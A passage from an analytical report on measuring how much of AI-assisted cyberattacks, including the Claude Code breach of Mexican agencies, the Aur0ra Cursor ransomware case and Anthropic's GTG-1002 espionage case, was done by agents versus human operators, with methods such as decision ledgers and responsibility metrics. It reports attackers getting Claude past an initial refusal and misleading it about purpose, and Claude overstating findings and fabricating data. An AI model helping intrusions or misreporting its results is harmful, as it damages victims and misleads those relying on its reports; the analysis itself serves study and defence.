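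The custom analysis program causes a bigger problem, because it was the largest single piece of AI work in the campaign but barely changes the count. The program was 17,550 lines long, collected data from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers and sent it to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports. Starting such a program takes one command. That command counts as one manual step if the operator typed it, or as one of Claude Code's 5,317 commands if Claude Code ran it.

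If each report instead counts as one AI step, the AI systems' share rises to 82 percent, or 73 percent with the prompts included. The program's requests to collect the data belong to the automation baseline because ordinary code made them. Writing the program's 17,550 lines took far more work than starting it, but a count of remote commands leaves out that writing, as well as the writing of the 414 other attack scripts that Gambit recovered.

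| What counts as a step | AI steps | All steps | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote commands | 5,317 | 7,089 | 75% |
| Remote commands and prompts | 5,317 | 8,177 | 65% |
| Claude's commands and prompts, without manual commands | 5,317 | 6,405 | 83% |
| Remote commands and GPT-4.1 reports | 7,914 | 9,686 | 82% |
| Remote commands, reports and prompts | 7,914 | 10,774 | 73% |

Every row except the one without manual commands assumes that the 75 percent and the 5,317 have the same base. The row without manual commands is roughly what Anthropic could calculate from its own logs, which don't include manual work.

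AI may have helped plan even the commands that the operator typed manually. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* quotes Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, who said the AI's reports contained "ready-to-execute plans" naming the next internal targets and the credentials to use. An operator who typed in such a plan carried out steps that the AI had worked out. However, *USMCA in the age of AI* (Miranda, 2026) quotes Gambit's own description of the breach as "a hybrid, human-directed operation", which is a reason not to read the 75 percent figure as a measure of the AI's control.

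Counting stolen records would give yet another picture. SOCRadar's list totals about 488 million records, 96 percent of them from the tax authority and the Mexico City registry. The 17,000 records of domestic violence victims taken from the state of Jalisco make up less than 0.004 percent, and so do the records taken from a water utility in Monterrey, where the attacker failed to get much further.

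All of these figures come from Gambit, which sells security services and benefits from attention to such attacks. No one appears to have independently recounted the commands. Check Point Research, Hackread and SOCRadar repeat Gambit's numbers, so their agreement adds no evidence. Unit 42 has connected the activity to a cluster of attacks it tracks itself, and VentureBeat reports that Anthropic investigated the breach and banned the accounts. Both are good reasons to believe the campaign happened and involved Claude, but neither confirms the 75 percent figure.

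The disputes have mostly been about other things. According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed reports that they had been breached. The security firm CovertSwarm questioned where the credentials in the AI's reports came from and suggested that the attacker was already inside before the AI work began. If so, the count would omit the hardest phase, getting in. But according to SOCRadar's account of the technical report, Claude Code helped the attacker get into at least one server at the tax authority within about 40 minutes of first refusing to help.

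### A speed-up in place of a share

In the Aur0ra case, Gambit estimated how much the agent sped up the attackers. The evidence again came from a server the attackers had left exposed. Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) describes 28 chat sessions between the hackers and the Cursor agent, which carried out hundreds of malicious operations. Coker puts the number of victims at ten. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, told Reuters reporter Satter that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster" by letting them skip manual work.

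This speedup and the 75 percent of commands are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Someone who works 50 percent faster finishes a ten-hour job in 6.7 hours, which saves a third of the time. At 30 percent faster, the job takes 7.7 hours. But people also say "50 percent faster" when they mean 50 percent less time. Sela may have meant that, in which case the job would take five hours and the attackers would have doubled their speed.

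A standard formula relates the share of work to the speed-up. If the operator hands the agent a fraction p of the original working hours, and the agent does that part s times as fast, the campaign takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time. For example, if the agent gets 75 percent of the hours and works twice as fast as the person, the campaign takes 0.25 + 0.375, or 62.5 percent, of its original time, which makes it 60 percent faster. So an agent could do three quarters of the work and produce a speed-up not far above Sela's range.

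The formula also gives the agent's share of the work from the speed-up. If the agent's part took no time at all, a speed-up of 30 to 50 percent means that it replaced 23 to 33 percent of the human hours. If it worked twice as fast as a person, it replaced 46 to 67 percent. Nobody has published the agent's speed in this case, so Sela's estimate is compatible with the agent doing from about a quarter to two thirds of the work, or more if it was less than twice as fast as a person.

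One advantage of a speed-up over a share of commands is that failure doesn't inflate it. The Aur0ra agent's retries add to its command count, but they also take up the attackers' time, which reduces the speed-up. The handful of refusals that made the hacker restart the conversation reduce it too. However, measuring a speed-up requires a comparison, and there was none. Sela's "probably" is an expert's impression from reading the logs, and Satter reports that Reuters could not independently establish how far the agent had helped with the break-ins. A proper estimate would need similar operators to attempt similar tasks on a test network, with and without the agent.

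It would also have to specify which part of the campaign became faster. The Aur0ra operators had already obtained the credentials or other access to each victim's network that they gave the agent. Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, likewise describes the group as handing stolen credentials to its agents, which then moved through the network towards administrator access. A ransomware campaign also continues after the break-in. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K*, based on an Aurora operator's exposed server, covers the negotiation with a victim and the movement of the payment through a laundering network. If the part that used the agent took 20 hours of a 60-hour campaign, making it 50 percent faster would save 6.7 hours and make the whole campaign only 12.5 percent faster.

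## Counting decisions and human checkpoints

The Aur0ra operators already had access to their victims' networks when they began using the agent, so a person had chosen the victims before the agent ran a command. A count of commands leaves out that choice, so an analyst also has to count the campaign's decision points. The agent's decision share is the fraction of those points that the agent decided. At some decision points, called human checkpoints, the agent waits for a person to approve, change or stop its next action.

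### The decision ledger

A decision ledger is a table with one row for each decision point in a campaign. Before reading the record, the analyst writes down what will count as a decision, for instance any choice that changed which systems the attack reached, how much harm it did or whether it continued. An analyst who picks the rule afterwards can unintentionally choose the one that gives the most striking number.

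The analyst then works through the record in chronological order. Each row lists the options that were open, who decided, the evidence for who decided, and whether anyone could still have undone the result. A row includes only options that the agent or the operator had found by then. If the agent had found one working password and no other way in, using that password was not a choice of method, though going ahead at all may still have been a choice. The analyst can enter "unknown" for who decided, which makes the decision share a range.

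It helps to sort the rows into five kinds: victim, objective, method, escalation and stopping. Escalation means a step that raises the stakes, such as moving from reading data to stealing or destroying it. The ledger below covers the invented case of the man who sends an agent after a firm's data and approves the theft on his phone. In this version, the agent ends the run by itself after taking the data.

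| Kind | Decision | Other options open | Who settled it | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Steal data to sell | Another crime, or none | Operator | Yes, until the attack began |
| Victim | This firm | Other firms | Operator | Yes, until the agent touched its systems |
| Method | The way in | Several weak points the agent had found | Agent | Partly, since the attempt left traces |
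| Method | Which machines to move to | Other reachable machines | Agent | Partly |
| Objective | Customer database | Payroll | Agent | Yes, until the data left |
| Escalation | Send the data out | Stop there | Operator, at a checkpoint | No |
| Stopping | End after one database | Go on to payroll | Agent | Yes, he could restart it |

The agent made four of the seven decisions, or 57 percent. If the one irreversible decision counts three times as much as the others, the agent's share falls to four ninths, or 44 percent. The weighted share is the total weight of the agent's decisions divided by the total weight of all decisions. Since the weights are a judgment, an analyst who uses them should publish the unweighted share too.

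Breaking decisions down by kind is more useful than either percentage. Most intrusions involve one choice of victim and dozens of choices of method, so a single percentage mostly reflects who chose the methods. Anthropic avoided this problem in its coding study by reporting planning and execution decisions separately.

### The missing denominator

Human checkpoints are easy to count because at each one the scaffold pauses, displays a request and logs the reply with a time. The agent's own choices are harder to count. Each command is one of a vast number the model could have written, and the log shows that command, sometimes with a few lines of reasoning, but seldom the alternatives.

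A report may give a reliable count of human decisions but no count of the agent's. If people made five decisions in a campaign, the agent's share is 50 percent if it made five others, 90 percent if it made 45, and 99 percent if it made 495. Anthropic's estimate of perhaps four to six human decision points per campaign in the 2025 espionage case does not include a count of the agent's decisions.

Experimenters who study agents can avoid the problem by defining the denominator in advance. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes a design for testing when to interrupt an agent. The experimenters specify beforehand which moments are eligible for an intervention and count them separately from the agent's actions, although the two can coincide. Even then, the total number of eligible moments is random and may depend on earlier interventions. The same would happen in an attack. If an operator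 refuses one route into a network and the agent proposes three others, the refusal creates new decision points, so a strict operator can end up with more recorded decisions than a careless one.

Some human control leaves no trace in the logs. When an agent keeps going unless someone stops it, an operator who sees a risky step coming and lets it happen has arguably made a decision, but the log looks the same as if nobody had been watching.

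One way to get a total number of decisions is to have a model list the meaningful ones made by the people and by the agent, as Anthropic did for its coding sessions. The total depends on what the model counts as meaningful, so two campaigns are comparable only if the same model, with the same instructions, has classified similar logs of both. Otherwise, it is safer to list the human decisions and give a minimum for the agent's, for example "people made five decisions, and the agent made at least twelve that changed the outcome".

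### The quality of an approval

A record of five approvals can mean that a person ran the operation or only that they tapped "yes" five times. How long the person took, what they saw, and how often they refused help to distinguish the two.

Approval time is informative mainly when it is short. Someone who approves a 600-word summary after four seconds has not read it, since reading that much takes two minutes or more. A 40-minute gap shows very little, because the operator may have been studying the request or doing something else.

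What the person saw matters more. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask whether people should answer for an action if everything they knew about it came from the system that recommended it. They argue that simply putting a human into the loop does not ensure that the human has a meaningful role. They were writing about weapons and other lawful systems, where a person may be blamed for a machine's failure, but their point about information also applies to criminals. In the invented case, the request on the man's phone might have read "Send the customer database?" or only "Upload 2 GB?". If it named the database, he approved both the upload and the agent's choice of data, but if it gave only the size, he decided that something should leave the network and the agent alone decided what. A good ledger therefore records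 who proposed each action, who approved it, and what the request contained.

An agent's summary can also be wrong. The JADEPUFFER code, for example, contains an unsupported comment about a backup. An operator who relied on that comment to approve a deletion would have approved something other than what happened.

Refusals are the clearest sign that a checkpoint had an effect, and an operator who edits a request before approving it has exercised control too. The absence of refusals is harder to interpret. Someone who refuses 45 percent of requests will still approve five in a row about one time in twenty, so five approvals out of five don't rule out an operator who refuses often. Fifty approvals out of fifty would suggest a refusal rate below about 6 percent. But a low rate need not mean carelessness, because an operator who has watched an agent make 200 sound choices has good reason to stop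 checking. Douer and Meyer's model assumes a rational person, who follows a reliable system's advice more readily than an unreliable one's.

Published accounts of attacks seldom give approval times, the text of requests or the number of refusals. Providers could often get all three from their logs, at least when approvals passed through their own products. Including these details would add more to a report than a more precise estimate of the AI's share of the work.

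### Standing instructions

A standing instruction is an order written in advance, in a prompt, file or configuration, that settles later choices without a person present. Standing instructions make the number of checkpoints an unreliable measure of human control, because an operator can write down a decision once and never appear in the log again.

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an intrusion from the second quarter of that year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, traced the campaign to an actor who was probably after money. The attacker broke into an organization's cloud infrastructure, then assembled a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. Playbooks written beforehand as text files guided the scanning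 and credential theft. The operation compromised thousands of third-party credentials, and planning, building and running it took less than six hours.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* makes clear that the six hours began only after the cloud break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* opens by crediting agents with that break-in too, but its fuller account says the attacker compromised the infrastructure in order to deploy them, which fits the other reports. A ledger would therefore attribute both the choice of that first victim and the objective to the operator.

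The remaining decisions are harder to attribute. ITPro reports that the agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and carried out the logic for switching internet addresses, all without manual intervention. CyberInsider says only that the work did not require continuous human input, which would allow for an occasional message from the operator. Switching addresses according to a prepared logic looks like a choice already made in the playbook. But the playbook can hardly have contained fixes for errors that nobody foresaw. The choice of third-party victims is harder still to attribute. Presumably nobody picked them one by one, and the scan selected whoever had the weakness it was looking for. In that case the operator chose a type of victim and left the choice of individual victims to the software.

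A workable test of who made a decision is to count the actions that would have complied with the instruction, given what the agent knew at the time. The operator made the decision in advance if there was only one such action, and the agent made it if there were several. For example, "If an address is blocked, use the next one on the list" is the operator's decision about how to respond to a block, while "avoid getting blocked" leaves that decision to the agent.

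The analyst also has to decide how often to count a rule. Suppose a playbook has 12 rules, and the agents apply them 3,000 times and make 20 choices that the rules leave open. The agents' share of the decisions is 100 percent if every application is credited to them, and 0.7 percent (20 of 3,020) if every application is credited to the operator. It is 63 percent (20 of 32) if each rule is counted once, as a decision the operator made when adopting it. The last count is the most sensible because applying a clear rule involves no choice, but it requires the text of the playbook, which victims almost never have.

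Even the text may not show who made the decisions. Operators can get a playbook from a chatbot or copy someone else's. The Aur0ra gang, for instance, told its agent to follow an attack plan generated earlier. An operator who adopts a generated plan without reading it makes one decision, to trust the plan, while the model made the many choices in it.

Google also found a server running an agent platform called "Recon", with instruction and memory files in its exposed directories. CyberInsider reports that the platform later appeared as a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Files like these are probably the best evidence of standing instructions that investigators will get, although they cannot tell from a directory listing which instructions were in force on a given day.

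There is reason to expect more attackers to replace human checkpoints with written rules. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in a statement to The Hacker News that criminals would gravitate to attacks "faster than we can respond to". Each checkpoint slows an attacker, while a rule in a file takes almost no time. An operator who turns ten checkpoints into ten rules speeds up the campaign and leaves fewer human actions in the log, but still makes the same ten decisions. According to CyberInsider, Google cautioned in September that the activity did not amount to fully autonomous hacking. Google's November announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), ran under the line "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived." Neither statement gives a count of decisions.

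### Intervention rates

Researchers have proposed formal measures of human involvement for ordinary agents and automated systems, and some of them can be applied to attacks. The simplest is the human intervention rate. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) treats manual approvals, corrections and rollbacks as interventions and gives two formulas:

Intervention rate = (1/N) × Σ hᵢ

Interventions per step = Σ Hᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

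N is the number of tasks. Presumably, hᵢ is 1 if a person stepped in during task i and 0 otherwise, Hᵢ is the number of interventions in that task, and Tᵢ is its number of steps. If an operator sends agents against 20 companies, steps in on five of them, and makes eight interventions over 4,000 steps, the intervention rate is 25 percent and there are 0.002 interventions per step.

Both figures omit decisions a person made before the agent started, including the choice of all 20 companies. They also omit new instructions, because a prompt that sets the next task is not an approval, a correction or a rollback. Many of the 1,088 prompts in the Mexican government breach probably set new tasks, so the rate would miss the operator's main means of control.

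*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) offers related measures for people who share a web browser with an agent. Its "intervention intensity" is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps. This is another form of the work share, so an intensity of 0.25 corresponds to an agent's work share of 1/1.25, or 80 percent. It measures how much people did but reveals little about what they decided. The paper also computes the average position of human steps within a task, but if an operator acts only at the start and end, the average falls near the middle, where he did nothing. The handback rate, the fraction of interventions after which the agent resumes work, is more useful. A low rate in a set of intrusions would suggest that operators let agents get them inside and then took over permanently.

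Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, combine interventions with success. For a set of tasks, their measure is:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k interventions) / (all tasks attempted)

Suppose agents attack 100 companies and break into 26, ten of them with no interventions, eight with one and eight with more. The task completion rate with no interventions (TCR@0) is 10 percent. With at most one intervention (TCR@1) it is 18 percent, and with no limit it is 26 percent. Comparing these rates shows how much the agents' success depended on help, which a count of interventions alone does not show. For a campaign against a single victim, each rate can only be 0 or 100 percent.

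The measure comes from tests of defenses against hijacked agents, and some of its assumptions fit attacks poorly. Kolluri and colleagues count the actions that would have needed approval and assume the person approves them. They total these interventions, which they call the human-in-the-loop load, only for successful tasks, reasoning that a user would have rejected some actions in the failed ones. In an attack, a person's rejections are among the best evidence of human judgment, so they belong in the count.

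Their results also show how easily the number of interventions can change. In one of their examples, an agent must carry out ten items listed in an email from an untrusted source. The user can approve ten separate actions or endorse the email once. Their agent plans around the security rules and asks for such endorsements, which cut interventions by up to 1.9 times compared with an earlier design, with the same underlying security mechanism. An attacker's scaffold could likewise halve the number of interventions by bundling them, even though the person would have authorized the same actions.

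### Degree of responsibility

Another family of measures starts from cause and effect. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of an event for an outcome as:

1 / (1 + k)

An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before changing that event alone would change the outcome. If the event is not a cause, its degree is 0. For example, if a candidate wins all 11 votes in an election, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by six votes to five, each of the six votes is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

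Suppose an attack needs one approval and two operators both give it. Each approval has a degree of 1/2. If the scaffold instead requires both approvals, each has a degree of 1. A count of checkpoints misses this sensible distinction because it records two approvals either way.

However, the degrees are not shares that add up to 100 percent. If an intrusion needed the operator's choice of firm, the agent's discovery of a way in and the operator's final tap, all three have a degree of 1. So does any trivial step the attack would have failed without. Most intrusions are chains of necessary steps, so the measure will often give nearly everything in the ledger the same score.

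The result also depends on how the analyst models the events. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. In a simple model, her throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. If the model also includes which rock hit, the degree is 1. It returns to 1/2 if the analyst rules out the far-fetched case in which Billy throws and misses. The same problem arises when two agents try to get the same password and one gets it first.

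Their companion measure, the degree of blame, is better suited to judging approvals. It is a person's expected degree of responsibility, given what they believed before acting. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An operator who approves a command he thinks has a 20 percent chance of wiping a database has a degree of blame of 0.2 for the loss, even if his approval was decisive. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what someone should have known, which would raise the figure for an operator who approved the request without reading it.

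The definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. They do not distinguish an operator who wanted the database gone from one who accepted the risk. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement of the underlying definition of cause that accounts for what is normal, since people's judgments about causes depend on it. To apply this refinement to an attack, the analyst would have to decide what is normal for a criminal's agent, and there is no agreed answer.

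### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer object that the 1/(1 + k) formula is deterministic and describes one known set of past actions, whereas a system designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average. This objection matters less for an investigator, who is studying past actions. Still, Douer and Meyer's alternative, the responsibility quantification (ResQu) model, has the advantage of producing a true share between 0 and 1.

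It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, the entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result known in advance has an entropy of 0. The human's share is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system takes. The Y variables are the information the automation acquired, its analysis, and the action it selected. The numerator is the uncertainty about Z that remains once all the Y variables are known. In the model, this uncertainty can come only from the human. When a system recommends one of two actions and a person makes the final decision, the formula reduces to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the recommendation.

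Suppose an agent recommends "go" and "stop" equally often, and the human reverses one in ten of each. Given the recommendation, the outcome matches it with probability 0.9, so the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. Overall, "go" and "stop" are still equally likely outcomes, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The human's share is therefore about 0.47, although the human changed only 10 percent of outcomes.

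Both numbers are correct. The person changed the result 10 percent of the time. The 0.47 is the fraction of the uncertainty about the result that remains if you know only the agent's recommendations, and it is high because occasional, unpredictable reversals leave a lot of uncertainty. Readers who see "47 percent human" will almost certainly take it to mean something closer to how often the person changed the result.

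| Agent's recommendations | What the human does | Outcomes changed | Human's ResQu share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half "go", half "stop" | Reverses 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.47 |
| 90% "go", 10% "stop" | Reverses 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.69 |
| Always "go" | Refuses 1 in 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Always "go" | Always agrees | 0% | Undefined (0/0) |
| Half "go", half "stop" | Always agrees | 0% | 0 |
| Half "go", half "stop" | Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 |
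| Half "go", half "stop" | Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 |

A person who carefully reads and approves every request scores 0, the same as one who approves them all unread, while a person who decides by coin toss scores 1. The model measures how much the outcome varies independently of the automation, and careful agreement produces no such variation. Subtracting the human's share from 1 does not give the agent's decision share, because the remainder includes every case where the person would have reached the same conclusion alone.

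The rows in which the agent always says "go" matter most for attacks, because a scaffold usually asks the operator for approval only when the agent wants to proceed. A log of checkpoints therefore contains almost nothing but "go" recommendations. With such a log, the human's share is 1 if the operator ever refused and undefined otherwise, so the model can't give intermediate values. Calculating those would also require a record of the agent's decisions to hold back.

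The model also gives every outcome equal weight, so a refusal to scan one more machine counts as much as a refusal to destroy a hospital's records. It assumes that the system is stationary, meaning that the probabilities stay the same over time. But users of Claude Code turn to automatic approval more often as they gain experience, and there is no reason to think criminals are different. Douer and Meyer acknowledge the assumption and advise caution where it fails. A follow-up, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), applies the model in a demonstration, describes the result as a proof of concept, and leaves more complex automation to future work.

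Their main finding was that a person can have the final word and still have little responsibility for the outcome. In their analysis of a weapon that finds targets and asks a person to authorize each strike, the person's share of responsibility was often low. A report of human approval is therefore not enough to show that people controlled a malicious campaign.

Any estimate for a single campaign is fragile because it rests on few decisions. With ten "go" and ten "stop" recommendations, the human share is 0 if humans reverse none, 0.47 if they reverse one of each, and 0.72 if they reverse two of each. Most public accounts of attacks record fewer than twenty decisions.

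## Checking the claim that AI did 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign

The best-known work share is Anthropic's claim that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the 2025 espionage campaign. Some headlines rounded this up to 90 percent. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for actors who misuse AI. The group got into a handful of its roughly 30 targets, four according to VentureBeat. Anthropic also published a figure for the number of human decisions and two examples with times, so the claim can be checked against the company's own figures.

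### Where people approved the agent's work

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting up | Very little | Chose the targets, built the scaffold, misled the model about the purpose |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets at once and listed hundreds of services | Reviewed the findings before testing began |
| 3. Finding weaknesses | Looked for flaws, wrote attack code and tested it | Approved the move to active exploitation |
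| 4. Credentials and movement | Collected and tried passwords, mapped the internal network | Reviewed the credentials and authorized some or all of their use |
| 5. Data collection | Searched databases, extracted data, sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take and keep |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records of the attack throughout | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

The account of the phase 2 review comes from an interview with Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he says Claude returned a list of what it had found and did not start testing until a person had looked at it.

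The approvals may have limited the agent less than the table suggests. In phase 3, the agent had tested its attack code against the target and confirmed that it would work before anyone approved exploitation. Anthropic describes the phase 4 approval in two ways. In one passage, people authorized the use of stolen credentials to move through the network. In another, they only had to authorize access to particularly sensitive systems, so the agent could have reached most machines without approval.

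The phase 5 approval is the most doubtful. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the agent created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results to a "local system" before the operator reviewed anything. Anthropic does not specify whether that system was the operator's own machine or one inside the victim's network. If it was the operator's, the data had already left the victim, and the operator only decided what to keep. If it was inside the victim's network, the approval came in time to stop the theft.

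### What the 80 to 90 percent rests on

Anthropic bases the figure on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". It has not published the unit it counted, the total number of steps or how many of those steps humans carried out, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

Anthropic has also described the total in several ways. The full report says 80 to 90 percent of "tactical operations", while the shorter web summary says 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted the difference at the time. A month later, Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress that the figure was 80 to 90 percent of "the work that previously required humans to do" (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). His written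 statement referred to campaign tasks.

These are four different totals. Choosing targets, for example, is part of the campaign but hardly a tactical operation, and a routine network scan is a task but not work that previously required humans. Careful counts of all four would give the same range only by coincidence. More likely, the range is a rough judgment that Anthropic has worded differently for different audiences.

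The peak request rate is good evidence that software made those requests, but it doesn't show how much work people did during the rest of the campaign, so it can't establish the 80 to 90 percent figure. The web summary first claimed thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. At two per second, 3,000 requests take 25 minutes, so the peak may have covered only a small part of the campaign.

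The figure also cannot be a simple count of requests. If the agent made 1,000 requests against one target and people stepped in six times, its share would be 99.4 percent. For its share to be between 80 and 90 percent, people would have had to make between 111 and 250 requests. Anthropic must therefore have counted something larger than a request or adjusted the count by judgment.

Anthropic also points out that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, and interprets this as a sign that the model was analyzing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people. But a model summarizing a large file for a person also takes in far more than it writes. In the database example, the agent's last step was to write a summary report, which the operator then reviewed.

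The figure fits better as an estimate of human labor. Graham's written statement gives a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a 10-person team managed by one operator, then gives the 80 to 90 percent as an example. Klein also told CyberScoop that the work would have taken about ten people. If one operator managed the equivalent of ten people, the agent did 10/11 of the work, or 91 percent. If the operator was one of the ten, it did 90 percent. A share of 80 percent would mean a team of five, including the operator. The percentage and the team size may therefore be the same estimate stated in two ways, in which case neither confirms the other.

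Both probably leave out the work of building the scaffold, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". If the attacks would have taken ten people two weeks, or 800 hours, and the operator did 80 of them, the agent's share is 90 percent. If two developers had also spent a month building the scaffold, that would add 320 hours of human work, and the agent's share would fall to 720 of 1,120 hours, or 64 percent. Leaving out the building work is reasonable when estimating how much human work the next attack will need, because the group can reuse the scaffold. It is harder to justify when describing who did the work in this campaign.

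### Recomputing the share from the published times

Anthropic gives time ranges for the agent and the human operator in two examples. In the first, the agent spent 1 to 4 hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and, after approval, getting in and exploring. The operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the second, the database theft, the agent spent 2 to 6 hours and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

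| Example | Agent's time | Operator's time | Agent's share, full range | Agent's share if longer runs had longer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 60–240 minutes | 2–10 minutes | 86–99% | 96–97% |
| Database theft | 120–360 minutes | 5–20 minutes | 86–99% | 95–96% |

The lowest values assume that the shortest run had the longest review, which seems unlikely. If longer runs had longer reviews, the agent's share of the time was about 95 to 97 percent, above the published range of 80 to 90 percent.

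A successful intrusion that consisted of both examples would have taken the agent 3 to 10 hours and people 7 to 30 minutes. For the agent's share to be 80 to 90 percent, people would have had to spend between 20 minutes and two and a half hours. The extra time might have gone into choosing the target, persuading the model to cooperate and checking results. Anthropic also may not have measured the shares by time. It puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", and ten minutes spent on a difficult decision may count as more effort than ten minutes of waiting for a scan.

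It is unclear whether the times in either example were measured from logs or are rounded illustrations. The times also seem to cover only the reviews themselves. Klein said that usage logs showed the group mostly working from nine to six and not at weekends, and Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the operators took lunch breaks. An agent that needed only ten minutes of attention every few hours could have worked through most of the night. The pattern may only reflect when people started the runs, since a run of a few hours fits into a working day, but one would also expect it if somebody was watching for much of the time.

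If operators also supervised the agents between approvals, the time spent on approvals understates the human share of the work. Suppose one operator spends an eight-hour day supervising four agents that each run for six hours, and 40 minutes of that day go to approvals. The agents account for 24 of the 32 total hours, or 75 percent. If only the 40 minutes count as human work, the agents' share is 97 percent.

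### Four to six decisions per target

According to Anthropic's web summary, people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". This may be a count for each target, though readers could easily take it as the total for the whole operation because the summary's title calls the operation one campaign. The full report also uses "campaign" for an attack on a single target, as when operators "began campaigns by inputting a target" and the agent kept separate records for each active campaign.

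The estimate makes sense only per target. Anthropic's report describes at least four human decisions in a completed attack: choosing the target, approving exploitation, authorizing the use of credentials and approving the final data. Four successful break-ins would have involved at least 12 approvals, on top of the choice of 30 targets. The total could be as low as six only if operators approved many targets at once, but Anthropic describes them as reviewing findings about particular systems.

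If all 30 attacks had gone through every stage, people would have made 120 to 180 critical decisions. Most attacks failed, so the real number was probably lower. If each of the 26 failures involved two decisions, the choice of target and the review after reconnaissance, and each of the four successes involved four to six, the total would be 68 to 76. Reading "4-6" as the total for the operation would then understate the number of decisions by a factor of more than ten.

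Anthropic's account suggests that the agent may have made at least six kinds of choice for each successful target: which weakness to pursue, how to exploit it, which credentials to try where, which machines to explore, whether to create an account for later access, and which data was valuable. If each kind counts once, the agent made 50 to 60 percent of the decisions. But it had hundreds of services to choose from, so it could easily have made dozens of choices of one kind, which would raise its share above 90 percent.

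The operators may also have settled some of these choices in advance. Anthropic first describes Claude as the "orchestration system" that broke attacks into tasks. In the next paragraph, it describes Claude as an "execution engine" within a larger automated system, whose orchestration logic managed the moves between phases. If code that people had written decided what came next, those choices were standing instructions and should not count as the agent's.

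Opinions differ on how much the approvals mattered. Graham listed them among the campaign's critical limitations because the attack still needed a person to progress. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025) agrees that a person controlled each move between phases but calls this a "thin layer of supervisory human control". Jeff Sims of the security company Infoblox, quoted in AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, thought people still controlled the key decisions but expected machines to take over soon. All three are interpreting Anthropic's description, which lacks the detail needed to tell whether the approvals were real control or a formality.

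### Invented results and the cost of checking them

Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic concludes that the attackers had to validate every result carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It has not published an error rate.

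These errors affect the work share mainly through the checking they require. Suppose a campaign has 100 tasks, of which the agent reports finishing 90 and people do ten. If 20 of the agent's results are false and the analyst removes them, the agent's share falls only from 90 percent to 88 percent (70 of 80). But if people also check all 90 results, and each check takes a tenth as much work as a task, they do nine more tasks' worth of work and the agent's share falls to 79 percent (70 of 89). If each check takes half as much work as a task, the share is 56 percent.

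It is unclear how much the operators checked. In the first of Anthropic's examples, a person reviewed up to four hours of the agent's findings in no more than ten minutes, which is too little time to validate everything carefully. The operators may have checked very little, with Anthropic inferring the need for careful validation from the agent's errors, or they may have checked results with other tools. In the second case, that work would be missing from Anthropic's logs and from the 80 to 90 percent figure.

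The press accounts both draw on Klein but don't settle the question. CyberScoop says humans constantly validated and reviewed Claude's work, while SecureWorld reports that he described the operators as mostly giving simple oversight commands. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, suggests that the false results might explain why so few attacks succeeded. The low success rate would fit operators who checked too little, but well-defended targets would also explain it.

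### The critics and the replies

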